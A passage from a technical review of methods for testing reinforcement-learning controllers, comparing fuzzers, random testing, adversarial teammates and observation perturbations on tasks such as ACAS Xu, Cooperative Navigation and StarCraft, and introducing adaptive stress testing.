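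Random testing found more varied failures. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's t-SNE plot of failures from Cooperative Navigation, those from random testing were widely scattered, while those from the fuzzers formed a few clusters. In ACAS Xu, each method found some clusters that the others missed. Such plots can distort distances, especially when they reduce twelve dimensions to two, but the grid-cell counts by Chu and colleagues for ACAS Xu also suggest that random testing finds more varied failures.

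### Why the density carries little information

The density of a 100-state run is a product of 99 ratios, which is why Mazouni and Gotlieb found most values either close to zero or enormous. A slight but persistent difference in how well the mixtures fit a run is enough to move the density from one extreme to the other.

The same arithmetic explains why the threshold hardly mattered. Leaving aside the density of the first state, a run of 100 states falls exactly on the threshold of 0.01 if its ratios have a geometric mean of

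$$0.01^{1/99} \approx 0.955.$$

A threshold of 1 corresponds to a mean ratio of exactly 1. Raising the threshold a hundredfold to 1 therefore reclassifies only runs whose mean ratio lies between 0.955 and 1.

The result also depends on the units of measurement. If an engineer records one distance in units of two feet instead of one, the density of every state doubles, and so does every ratio. The density of a 100-state run grows by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, although the flight is the same. A fixed threshold such as 0.01 has no meaning until the tester has chosen a scale for every variable.

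A program could reduce the first problem by averaging the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, and then comparing each run with other runs instead of a fixed number. The replication did not test this. Its results are evidence against the density as Pang and colleagues defined it, and Mazouni and Gotlieb call for more research before anyone extends the conclusion to coverage guidance in general.

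### Six methods on three other tasks

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five test generators: an updated MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, QDFuzz and the generative method by Li and colleagues. They ran each method five times on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA, for twelve hours per run on the same hardware. They did not include ACAS Xu or methods designed specifically for teams of agents, so their results are stronger evidence about the tools than about the two controllers.

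The table gives the average number of failures that passed the check with a second policy and, in brackets, these failures as a share of all tests.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| Generative method | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
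| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Random testing came second in both MountainCar and BipedalWalker. It found more than five times as many failures as CureFuzz in MountainCar and eight times as many in BipedalWalker. Its main advantage was speed. It spends almost no time deciding what to test next, so it completed about 445,000 BipedalWalker tests, compared with about 87,000 for CureFuzz.

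The updated MDPFuzz came first in all three tasks, but its lead in MountainCar was only 2%, about as large as the variation between runs. In CARLA, the standard deviation was 55% of the average for the updated MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz. With five runs each, the order of the methods in CARLA is uncertain.

Kang and colleagues' version of MDPFuzz is almost certainly the unguided one. They write that they adopted an updated implementation because the replication had found that simpler heuristics often work better. Its speed also supports this reading. He and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds of analysis per BipedalWalker test for the original MDPFuzz, which would limit a twelve-hour campaign to about 44,500 tests even if the simulation took no time. Kang and colleagues' version ran about 359,000. Its success is therefore consistent with the replication's finding that mutating sensitive seeds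 and keeping those with low rewards works well once the fuzzer stops calculating densities.

It is unclear whether random testing would do as well against the fuzzers in ACAS Xu. Like MountainCar, ACAS Xu has a fast simulator and few numbers to vary, which favours random testing when the budget is measured in hours. But Mazouni and Gotlieb found that random testing was slower than expected in ACAS Xu, because drawing a random encounter with the routine they had borrowed took longer than mutating an existing encounter. A more efficient routine could remove this disadvantage.

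### Counting failures by cluster

Kang and colleagues measure the variety of failures by grouping similar ones into clusters and counting the clusters. They first compress the data with principal component analysis, which replaces many related numbers with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. They choose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer each item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. They accept more clusters only if doing so improves the coefficient by at least 20%.

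The same method measures input diversity when applied to the initial states and output diversity when applied to the runs that follow. The two can differ because many different starts can lead to the same kind of fall.

| Method | BipedalWalker, input | BipedalWalker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
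| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Generative method | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

Many of the scores are 2.0, which may mean either that the failures form two clusters or that they form no clear clusters. The silhouette coefficient is undefined for a single cluster, so two is the smallest number the method can normally return. In MountainCar, every method scored 2.0 for output diversity, so the measure couldn't distinguish between them.

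Kang and colleagues conclude that SeqDivFuzz is good at uncovering diverse behaviour, but their data only partly support this. They once describe its score of 8.0 in BipedalWalker as output diversity, but their results table lists that score as input diversity, and its output diversity there was the minimum. Random testing found almost as many kinds of fall as QDFuzz, which deliberately searches for variety. In CARLA, the updated MDPFuzz found the most failures but scored the minimum for output diversity, below random testing.

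Kang and colleagues also report that the methods found failures from almost entirely different initial states, and they recommend combining the methods. Doing so may well help, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it. BipedalWalker tests vary 15 numbers and CARLA tests vary 63. With so many possible initial states, two campaigns of random testing would also share almost none of the same exact failures. It would be better to count the clusters of behaviour that the methods have in common and compare that with the overlap between two runs of the same method.

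### The disagreement over CureFuzz

The two studies that ran both CureFuzz and MDPFuzz on BipedalWalker reached opposite results.

| Study | CureFuzz failures | MDPFuzz failures |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 658 | 126 |
| Kang and colleagues | 1,000 | 11,945 |

CureFuzz went from finding five times as many failures as MDPFuzz to finding one twelfth as many, mainly because MDPFuzz's count rose by a factor of 95.

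Using the original code, He and colleagues found 126 failures, close to the 124 that Pang and colleagues had found. Pang and colleagues' campaigns averaged 6,602 tests, while Kang and colleagues' averaged 359,301, or 54 times as many. The share of tests that failed also rose, from 1.9% to 3.3%, a factor of about 1.8. Multiplied together, these two factors give roughly the whole increase in failures, so the number of tests accounts for far more of it than the choice of tests.

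Removing the density analysis accounts for only part of the extra speed. A test took 6.5 seconds in Pang and colleagues' campaigns and 0.12 seconds in Kang and colleagues', but He and colleagues measured only 0.97 seconds for the analysis. The simulation itself must also have run much faster in the later study, and none of the teams explain why.

MDPFuzz probably beat CureFuzz so clearly because it no longer calculated the density. If Kang and colleagues had kept that calculation, it would have added 0.97 seconds to the 0.1 seconds that a random test took. Twelve hours would then have allowed about 40,000 tests, and at a failure rate of 3.3%, MDPFuzz would have found about 1,300 failures, close to the 1,000 that CureFuzz found. This estimate is rough because the timings come from different computers.

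Differences in how failures are counted explain little of the rise. Kang and colleagues treat two failures as different if either the initial state or the run differs, so nearly every failure counts separately. In He and colleagues' results for BipedalWalker, the total number of failures also equals the number of distinct failures. The check with a second policy can only lower Kang and colleagues' numbers.

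CureFuzz's total on BipedalWalker, however, may have been limited by the number of starting seeds. Kang and colleagues started with 1,000 seeds, and CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in each of five runs, which is very unlikely to be chance. They report that it discards seeds aggressively and had finished its search within eight hours. The natural explanation is that each seed produced one failure and was then discarded. The totals for MountainCar and CARLA don't match their numbers of seeds, so the rule may be more complicated.

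This limit alone doesn't explain the poor result. CureFuzz needed about 87 tests per failure in BipedalWalker, while random testing needed 55. The last few seeds may have been unusually hard to turn into failures, which would raise CureFuzz's average. Even so, He and colleagues didn't compare CureFuzz with random testing, so its lead over the original MDPFuzz in their results is no evidence that it beats random testing.

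The same doubt applies to their results for ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation, where CureFuzz was also compared with a version of MDPFuzz that still calculated densities. None of these studies compared CureFuzz with the unguided version of MDPFuzz on either controller.

### Repairs and alarms

For each repair of the BipedalWalker policy, Kang and colleagues used 10,000 steps from failed runs and 90,000 from ordinary ones. During retraining, the program was ten times as likely to pick a given step from a failed run as one from an ordinary run.

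The repair that used SeqDivFuzz's failures was the only one that reduced the number of failures found by all six methods, by between 2% and 80%. SeqDivFuzz supplied only 85 failures, compared with almost 9,000 from MDPFuzz. A small, varied set of failures may therefore be more useful for repair than a large one, but Kang and colleagues don't report repeating the repairs, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance.

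Random testing is especially useful for judging repairs because its choice of tests doesn't depend on the policy. It found fewer failures after three of the six repairs and more after the other three, including 28% more after the repair that used failures from the generative method.

CureFuzz's failure counts, by contrast, were almost useless for judging repairs. It found 804 failures before any repair and between 785 and 804 after each of the six, including those after which random testing found more failures. If the number of seeds limits CureFuzz's total, a repair can hardly change it, and the reported 0% improvement from CureFuzz's own repair does not show whether that repair worked.

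Random testing found 4,399 failures in the unrepaired policy in the repair experiments but 8,026 in the main comparison, although both campaigns reportedly lasted twelve hours. The other methods' totals were also lower in the repair experiments, by between 12% and 67%, and these differences are unexplained. Comparisons before and after a repair may still be fair, but the two sets of totals can't safely be combined.

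The monitor that Kang and colleagues trained to predict falls was at least 93% accurate for every combination of testing methods used to generate its training and test data. High accuracy is easier to reach here because only 30% of the samples came from failed runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. The lowest accuracy, 93.2%, came from training on failures found by random testing and testing on those found by CureFuzz. In that case the false-alarm rate was 0.24%, so nearly all the errors were missed falls. If the test data had the same 30% share of failures, the monitor missed about 22% of the falls.

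### Testing the hardest tasks first

Counting failures over twelve hours favours tools that find many similar ones. An engineer with a nearly flawless controller may care more about how many tests it takes to find the first failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses this measure to evaluate Prior Random Testing, which spreads tests evenly over the possible initial states but starts with the states a person expects to be hardest.

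The method builds an initial state one number at a time. Suppose a number can range from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method chooses a value at or near 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap between tests, is only 0.2 from the tests on either side. It then considers only the earlier tests closest to the chosen value, finds the largest gap in another number, and repeats this until the initial state is complete.

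Early tests tend to have extreme values because there is often plenty of room at the ends of a range. This suits Cart Pole, where a pole that starts far from upright is hard to balance. In MountainCar, the hardest start is near the middle, at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so Lin and colleagues rearrange the range to swap its ends with its centre. The method never uses a reward or the outcome of an earlier test, so a tester could write the whole list of tests before running any.

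Lin and colleagues tested it on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, MountainCar and Humanoid, a simulated walking robot whose initial state consists of 47 numbers. The policies were strong, failing in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests to the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
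| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Generative method | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing to find a failure. The 58% figure, for Humanoid, may overstate the saving. The Humanoid policy failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find one failure, not 1,261. Measured against 893, the saving is 41%. Lin and colleagues describe the minimum saving as 40% in one place and 50% in another.

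MDPFuzz was much faster in MountainCar, where the failures were somewhat off-centre and surrounded by low rewards. But its count of 96 tests apparently excludes the 2,000 passing tests it first received to build its corpus. With those included, MDPFuzz would have needed more tests than Prior Random Testing. For Humanoid, Lin and colleagues had to switch off the density calculation because it took about 553 seconds per test.

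The rewards help to explain where fuzzing fails. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so a fuzzer can't use the reward to tell which successes came closer to failure. In Lunar Lander, many safe starts also earn low rewards, which can draw the search away from the failures. This may be another reason Mazouni and Gotlieb's fuzzers did no better than random testing there. Their fuzzers did beat random testing in Cart Pole, but the two results can both be correct because Mazouni and Gotlieb tested a different policy and counted all failures instead of stopping at the first.

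Lin and colleagues did not run their method on Cooperative Navigation, but they list it among the tasks whose difficulty a tester can guess, and suggest that it is hardest when the agents start close together. This is plausible, because the agents then have little room to separate before they touch. The method would need to be adapted to use this idea, since it assigns a hard value to each number separately, while closeness depends on several positions at once. A tester could describe the first agent by its position and the other two by their distances from it, then start with small distances.

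ACAS Xu is not on their list. The obvious hard encounters are those where the aircraft start close together and approach quickly, but in the most extreme cases no turn can prevent a collision. A tester who started with the hardest encounters would first have to exclude these cases, because otherwise the first failure might not be caused by the network.

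## Tests that disturb the agents of a multi-agent team

Fuzzing the initial state of Cooperative Navigation moves the agents and landmarks, but each of the three agents keeps the two teammates it trained with and receives their exact positions. Such tests can't show what happens when one agent behaves unexpectedly or receives wrong information about another. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can overfit to their teammates' behaviour and do well only with partners who act as their training partners did.

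To test this dependence, something has to change during the run. A tester can replace an agent, falsify its observations or overwrite its actions.

### One wrong position

Suppose two landmarks lie on a line, L1 at 0 and L2 at −0.9. Agent A starts at −0.4 and agent B at 0.3, while agent C heads for a third landmark elsewhere. The agents have learned in training to leave each landmark to the nearest agent. B is 0.3 from L1 and A is 0.4 from it, so B should take L1 and A should turn towards L2.

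Now a sensor error shifts B's position in A's observations by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5. This makes A seem nearer to L1 than B is, so A heads for L1. B has correct observations and also heads for L1. The shift persists, so A still seems nearer at every later step, and the two collide.

The sensor error caused this collision, since the same start with correct observations would have ended without one. But the policy is also at fault under the rule that a failure is a fault if some policy could have prevented it, because agents that never moved would have avoided the collision. That rule is of little use here unless the tester states how large an error the policy must tolerate. If the specification allows errors of 0.2, A should have given way, because B might have been nearer. If it allows only 0.05, A chose correctly and the sensor was defective.

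Tolerating errors can leave a landmark uncovered. If B also had to allow for an error of 0.2, it would have to assume that A might be only 0.2 from L1, so both agents would give way.

B also contributed to the collision. It had accurate information and could have moved aside, but in training a teammate in A's position always turned away, so B never had to learn to yield. A better sensor would prevent this collision, but B would still fail to yield to any teammate that didn't turn away, whatever the reason.

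*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as a failure caused by incompatible choices among the agents rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone. The collision fits this definition, but an oracle that checks only for contact can't distinguish it from a collision caused by one agent steering badly.

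### Replacing teammates

ARTS (Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme), a method by Phan and colleagues, replaces some of the agents with antagonists. An antagonist is trained by reinforcement learning like any other agent, but its reward is the negative of the team's reward. ARTS trains one antagonist for each position in the team, in randomly mixed groups of ordinary agents and antagonists. A tester can then insert these antagonists into a different team without retraining them.

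Phan and colleagues describe the testing stage of ARTS as black-box. Training the antagonists requires a simulator and knowledge of its full state, but the test does not use the weights or gradients of the team under test. Kang and colleagues, however, list ARTS among methods that are slow because they often rely on white-box information.

The trials used a simulated factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines, not Cooperative Navigation. Four or eight agents had to visit machines in a required order and leave within 50 steps, without blocking each other on narrow conveyor belts. Phan and colleagues define the flaw probability as the share of the remaining normal agents that do not finish. The strongest antagonists raised it to 0.67 with four agents and 0.71 with eight.

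These two figures overstate the damage the antagonists did, because they are averages over six kinds of team. Two of the six did poorly in every test, and in another, no agent ever completed its tasks in the eight-agent factory, even during training. The antagonists' effect is clearer in the four-agent team trained with QMIX, a common algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. Almost all its agents finished their tasks in training. When antagonists replaced three of the four, the remaining agent finished at most half the time.

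Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, since an antagonist can block a belt. The same problem would arise in Cooperative Navigation if one agent tried to ram the others, because standing still would no longer be safe. A normal agent might escape by fleeing, but it would have to leave its landmark. A tester would have to decide whether escaping this way counts as success.

### Errors along the gradient

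Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, falsify observations instead. Their framework, MARLSafe, calculates how each number in an observation $s$ affects the score $Q$ of the agent's best action $a^*$, and shifts every number by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score:

$$\nu(s) = s - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s Q(s,a^*)\big).$$

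This requires white-box access to the network, or a substitute network similar enough for the same errors to work on both.

In the earlier example, a shift of 0.05 in two numbers is enough to mislead A. If B seems 0.05 farther away and L1 seems 0.05 closer, A's apparent distance to L1 is 0.35 and B's is 0.40. Neither error alone would have changed A's choice.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. If $n$ inputs each change the score at the same rate $g$, errors chosen in this way lower it by $n\varepsilon g$. Errors of the same size but random sign partly cancel, and typically change it by about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon g$. With 100 inputs, the chosen errors have ten times the effect of random ones. In Cooperative Navigation, fourteen numbers describe an agent's own position and velocity and the positions of two teammates and three landmarks, so the chosen errors would have about four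 times the effect.

Guo and colleagues used the StarCraft II Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles against the game's built-in opponent, instead of Cooperative Navigation. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2020)* had already shown in these battles that an attacker could control the whole team's reward by attacking one agent. MARLSafe also includes a "traitor" test, in which one agent learns to make the team lose without access to its teammates' weights or observations. The teammates' policies stay fixed. The table shows the share of 32 games that each team won, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. MAPPO is another algorithm for training teams.

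| Team | Undisturbed | False observations | One traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, QMIX | 97% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, MAPPO | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| 11 Marines, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| 11 Marines, MAPPO | 100% | 31% | 0% |

With false observations, the average team reward fell from nearly the maximum of 20 to between 9.8 and 17.9. Guo and colleagues write that the win rates of both algorithms fell below 15%, but their results show this only for QMIX. They suggest that the difference comes from training, because the two kinds of agent have identical networks.

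The traitor results are harder to interpret because part of the fall probably comes just from the team being one fighter short. Both sides normally have equal numbers, so even a traitor that did nothing would leave its team outnumbered against the hardest computer opponent.

A third test in MARLSafe reverses the sign of the highest 10% of rewards during training. None of the resulting teams won a game, and many agents ran from the enemy. This tests the training process, so it can't find faults in a finished controller.

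### Searching for the worst joint action

Making one agent choose badly doesn't always hurt the team, because its teammates may compensate. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) therefore look first for the actions that would damage the team most, then for observation errors that would produce those actions.

The first stage uses differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, here 400. Each candidate specifies which agents to disturb and an action for each. The program makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps it if it lowers the expected team reward. A separate network, trained on runs in which agents sometimes acted at random, estimates that reward. The second stage shifts the chosen agents' observations by up to 0.1 along the gradient towards the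 harmful action. The whole search repeats at every time step, so different agents can be disturbed at each step.

This requires more access than MARLSafe's observation test. The tester needs the policy's gradients, the full state of the game, and enough runs to train the extra network.

Zhou and Liu also used StarCraft and ran 32 games for each result. On teams trained with QMIX, they compared their method with random noise and with gradient errors that don't take the rest of the team into account. They applied both of these alternatives to randomly chosen agents.

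| Team | Undisturbed | Agents disturbed | Random noise | Gradient errors | Zhou and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 97% | 1 | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| | | 2 | 90% | 42% | 29% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97% | 1 | 100% | 65% | 52% |
| | | 2 | 94% | 13% | 10% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90% | 1 | 94% | 65% | 32% |
| | | 2 | 94% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90% | 1 | 90% | 61% | 35% |
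| | | 2 | 90% | 6% | 6% |

The search helped most when it could disturb only one agent of a large mixed team. With two agents disturbed, simple gradient errors did nearly as much damage as the search did in most cases. Zhou and Liu also conclude that some noise helps the agents, because several win rates rose. Each rise was one game out of 32, so chance could explain it.

Both StarCraft studies measure how far a disturbance lowers the win rate, and neither classifies individual lost games as faults. The drop shows that a team is sensitive to the disturbance, but not which defeats a better team would have avoided.

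Zhou and Liu planned to extend their method to algorithms with continuous actions, including MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced and tried on Cooperative Navigation. If each of three agents had only five possible moves, no evolutionary search would be needed. There are 15 ways to pick one agent and its move, and 75 ways to pick two agents and a move for each. A program could check all 90 in less time than the search takes to evaluate its first 400 candidates.

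### MASTest in Cooperative Navigation

Of the four approaches, only MASTest has results on Cooperative Navigation. MASTest, introduced in *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), overwrites an agent's action at critical moments in a run. The tester therefore needs to read the simulator's state and briefly take over an agent, which is less demanding than needing access to gradients.

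MASTest keeps a corpus of test cases, like a fuzzer. According to *FairTest* (2026), which uses MASTest as a baseline, it chooses what to change next based on the variety of the runs, earlier failures and how often states have occurred. To compare runs, it replaces exact positions with grid cells, so almost identical paths count as the same behaviour. It measures variety in each agent's behaviour as well as the team's.

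The individual and team measures are both useful, as a rough calculation shows. If a 10 × 10 grid covers the plane, one agent can be in 100 cells, and a campaign will soon visit them all. The individual measure could then miss an unusual formation made up of ordinary positions. Three agents have a million possible arrangements, so almost every run will contain a new one, and nearly everything could count as new under the team measure.

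In Cooperative Navigation, MASTest found 71% to 300% more failure patterns than the competing methods, and the average distance between the failures it found was 30% to 104% greater. Both results measure the variety of failures, not how often the disturbed team failed or how much reward it lost. The pattern figures may also reflect small counts, since twelve patterns against seven and three would give almost exactly these percentages.

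A failure after an overwritten action is also ambiguous. If the tester drives A into a stationary B, the collision is not evidence about either policy. But B had time to respond if the tester only makes A hesitate for one step and B runs into it two seconds later. To separate these cases, a tester could return to the moment just after the change and check whether another policy could still have prevented the collision.

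### Disagreement in an undisturbed team

Gross and colleagues argue that such disturbances mainly address security, and miss failures of cooperation that occur without any interference. Their method, DisQ, leaves the team alone and looks for initial states in which its members expect different results. The agents share a reward, so their estimates of the future reward should roughly agree. For each initial state $s$, DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

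$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \big|Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s)\big|,$$

where $Q_i^{\max}(s)$ is agent $i$'s estimate for its best action. If three agents' estimates are −95, −100 and −110, the differences are 5, 10 and 15, and $D$ is 30. DisQ runs the test only if $D$ exceeds a threshold, which it sets so that about 10% of random states qualify.

The tester needs each agent's value estimates but not its gradients. The method works for agents trained by Q-learning, which choose actions by comparing these estimates. It doesn't directly work for the team that Pang and colleagues tested, because that team's critics score the joint actions of all three agents.

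Gross and colleagues tested Cooperative Navigation with two to six agents. They counted a run as a failure if its total reward was as low as the lowest 5% of runs in random testing of the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of 5%, and the figures below measure only how well each method finds bad runs. The genetic search mixes and mutates the agents' starting positions to lower the reward.

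| Agents | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | shared | 5.0% | 5.5% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| 3 | shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | shared | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| 5 | shared | 5.0% | 6.8% | 19.2% | 22.0% |
| 6 | shared | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| 3 | separate | 5.0% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
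| 4 | separate | 5.0% | 7.6% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| 5 | separate | 5.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| 6 | separate | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Disagreement between agents is a useful warning when each agent has its own network, since DisQ then outperformed random testing for every team size. It is much less reliable when the agents share one network. In the standard three-agent team with a shared network, DisQ found fewer failures than random testing, and plain genetic search did far better. Agents with identical weights disagree only when their observations differ, so their disagreement may mean little.

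The reward threshold misses most collisions. In the two-agent team with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of the failed runs and 21.7% of the runs that did not fail. Because 95% of runs did not fail, about 23% of all runs contained a collision, and only a tenth of those counted as failures. With a shared network, about 16% of runs contained a collision, and 7% of those counted as failures.

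These rates are far higher than the one failure in 6,600 tests that Pang and colleagues reported, but the teams had different incentives. The agents that Gross and colleagues tested apparently had no reason to avoid each other. Gross and colleagues write that their reward penalises collisions, but the average rewards in their main comparison match those they report for a purely shared reward, which in this task leaves out the collision penalty. The rates are therefore weak evidence about teams that are penalised for colliding.

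DisQ also measured disagreement throughout each run in 5,000 tests of the two-agent team. With separate networks, disagreement exceeded the threshold at the start in 22% of failed runs and only later in another 60%. It also exceeded the threshold at some point in 38% of successful runs, compared with 82% of failed ones. A search that checks only initial states will therefore miss many of the moments when cooperation starts to break down.

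### Whether the disturbances are realistic

One objection to these tests is that real errors are not chosen to do the most harm to a particular network, at every step, in whichever agent matters most. Zhou and Liu's results support this objection. When they disturbed two QMIX agents, random noise lowered the win rate by at most 7 percentage points, while gradient errors within the same limit lowered it by 55 to 84. A team can therefore fail the gradient test completely and still work well with an ordinary noisy sensor. The false observations may also describe an impossible scene, for example if the same landmark is in a different place for each agent.

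Pang and colleagues object that altering a scene mid-run breaks its continuity. That objection is weaker here, because a false observation leaves every object where it was and an overwritten action is one the agent could have taken.

The reply to the objection is that sensors do fail and teammates do change. Phan and colleagues point to faulty hardware, software flaws and deliberate attacks, and Phan adds software updates in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*. An updated teammate may be just as capable but turn left where the old one turned right. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which draws on more than 82,620 experiments, found that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulations often handle real-world uncertainty badly.

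Random noise is also too mild a model of a broken sensor. Errors that change sign from step to step partly cancel, but a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction throughout a run, as in the example with A and B. A realistic test for Cooperative Navigation would therefore include constant shifts and delayed positions, with sizes based on measurements of real sensors. To test agents with unfamiliar teammates, a tester could combine agents from separate training runs, all of which are trying to cooperate. Phan and colleagues did this in their factory, where agents trained by simple Q-learning did poorly even with these cooperative partners. Those agents had also learned more slowly than the others, so weak policies, rather than the change of partners, may have caused some of the failures.

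## Searching for the most likely collisions

Whether a disturbance is realistic depends partly on how often it happens. The same is true of starting positions, and a count of failures ignores both. An operational failure rate weights each initial state by its probability, and when disturbances vary too, it has to weight them as well:

$$F = \sum_{s_0} \sum_{x} p(s_0)\, p(x \mid s_0)\, f(s_0, x).$$

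Here $s_0$ is the initial state, $x$ is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, such as an intruder's turns, and $f$ is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tester finds 100 failures in which an intruder dives at the ownship and one in which the intruder turns gently at the wrong moment. If encounters like the dives have a combined probability of one in a billion, and encounters like the gentle turn have a combined probability of one in 100,000, the gentle turn adds 10,000 times as much to the failure rate as the dives.

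### How many runs plain simulation needs

The simplest way to estimate $F$ is Monte Carlo simulation: draw runs independently from $p$ and count the share that fail. If none fail, the tester can still put an upper bound on the rate. The chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-F)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$F = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This calculation doesn't apply to fuzzing results, because mutants are neither independent nor drawn from $p$.

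Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. With $n$ runs and a failure rate of $F$, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{nF}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. The table assumes 0.04 seconds per run, roughly what an ACAS Xu test takes, excluding the fuzzer's own calculations.

| Failure rate | Runs without failure to show the rate is no higher | Time | Runs to measure it within 10% | Time |
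|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 minutes | 1 million | 11 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 33 hours | 100 million | 46 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3.8 years | 100 billion | 127 years |

Plain simulation worked for Julian and colleagues because their encounters were dangerous enough. If every encounter counts equally, their final networks had about 1,451 near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters, which gives a standard error of under 3%. In an earlier simulation of only 1.5 million encounters, the collision rate was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ for their first, larger network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, or about 191 events against 232. If the two samples were independent, that difference is only twice its standard error, so chance may explain part of the network's apparent advantage.

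These are rates per encounter, and most flight time involves no encounter. Jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). To compare a simulated rate with this figure, an analyst would have to multiply the simulated rate by the number of encounters per flight hour and by the chance that a near mid-air collision becomes an actual collision, which Katz and colleagues put below 0.1.

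### Where the probabilities come from

For aircraft, $p$ comes from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are close to each other. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers built the models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers extracted the encounters from these tracks and fitted a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on each other. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce unrealistic traffic.

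One network generates the initial state, and another generates each later step from the one before, so an aircraft that is already turning can be more likely to keep turning. When air traffic control directs both aircraft, the model generates their paths jointly, because a controller's instructions to one pilot often depend on what the other is doing. For aircraft flying by sight without such instructions, the model generates each path separately.

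### A decision process for the tester

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely run that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set this up as a second Markov decision process. The collision-avoidance system becomes part of the environment, and the tester's actions are the disturbances. At each step the tester picks a disturbance $x_t$, which could be a gust of wind, a sensor error, a slow response by the pilot or a manoeuvre by the intruder. The tester's reward is

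$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a constant of zero or more and $d$ is the miss distance, the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a run that misses by 600 ft earns more than one that misses by 6,000. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product of the likelihoods, so among failing runs the tester earns most from the likeliest.

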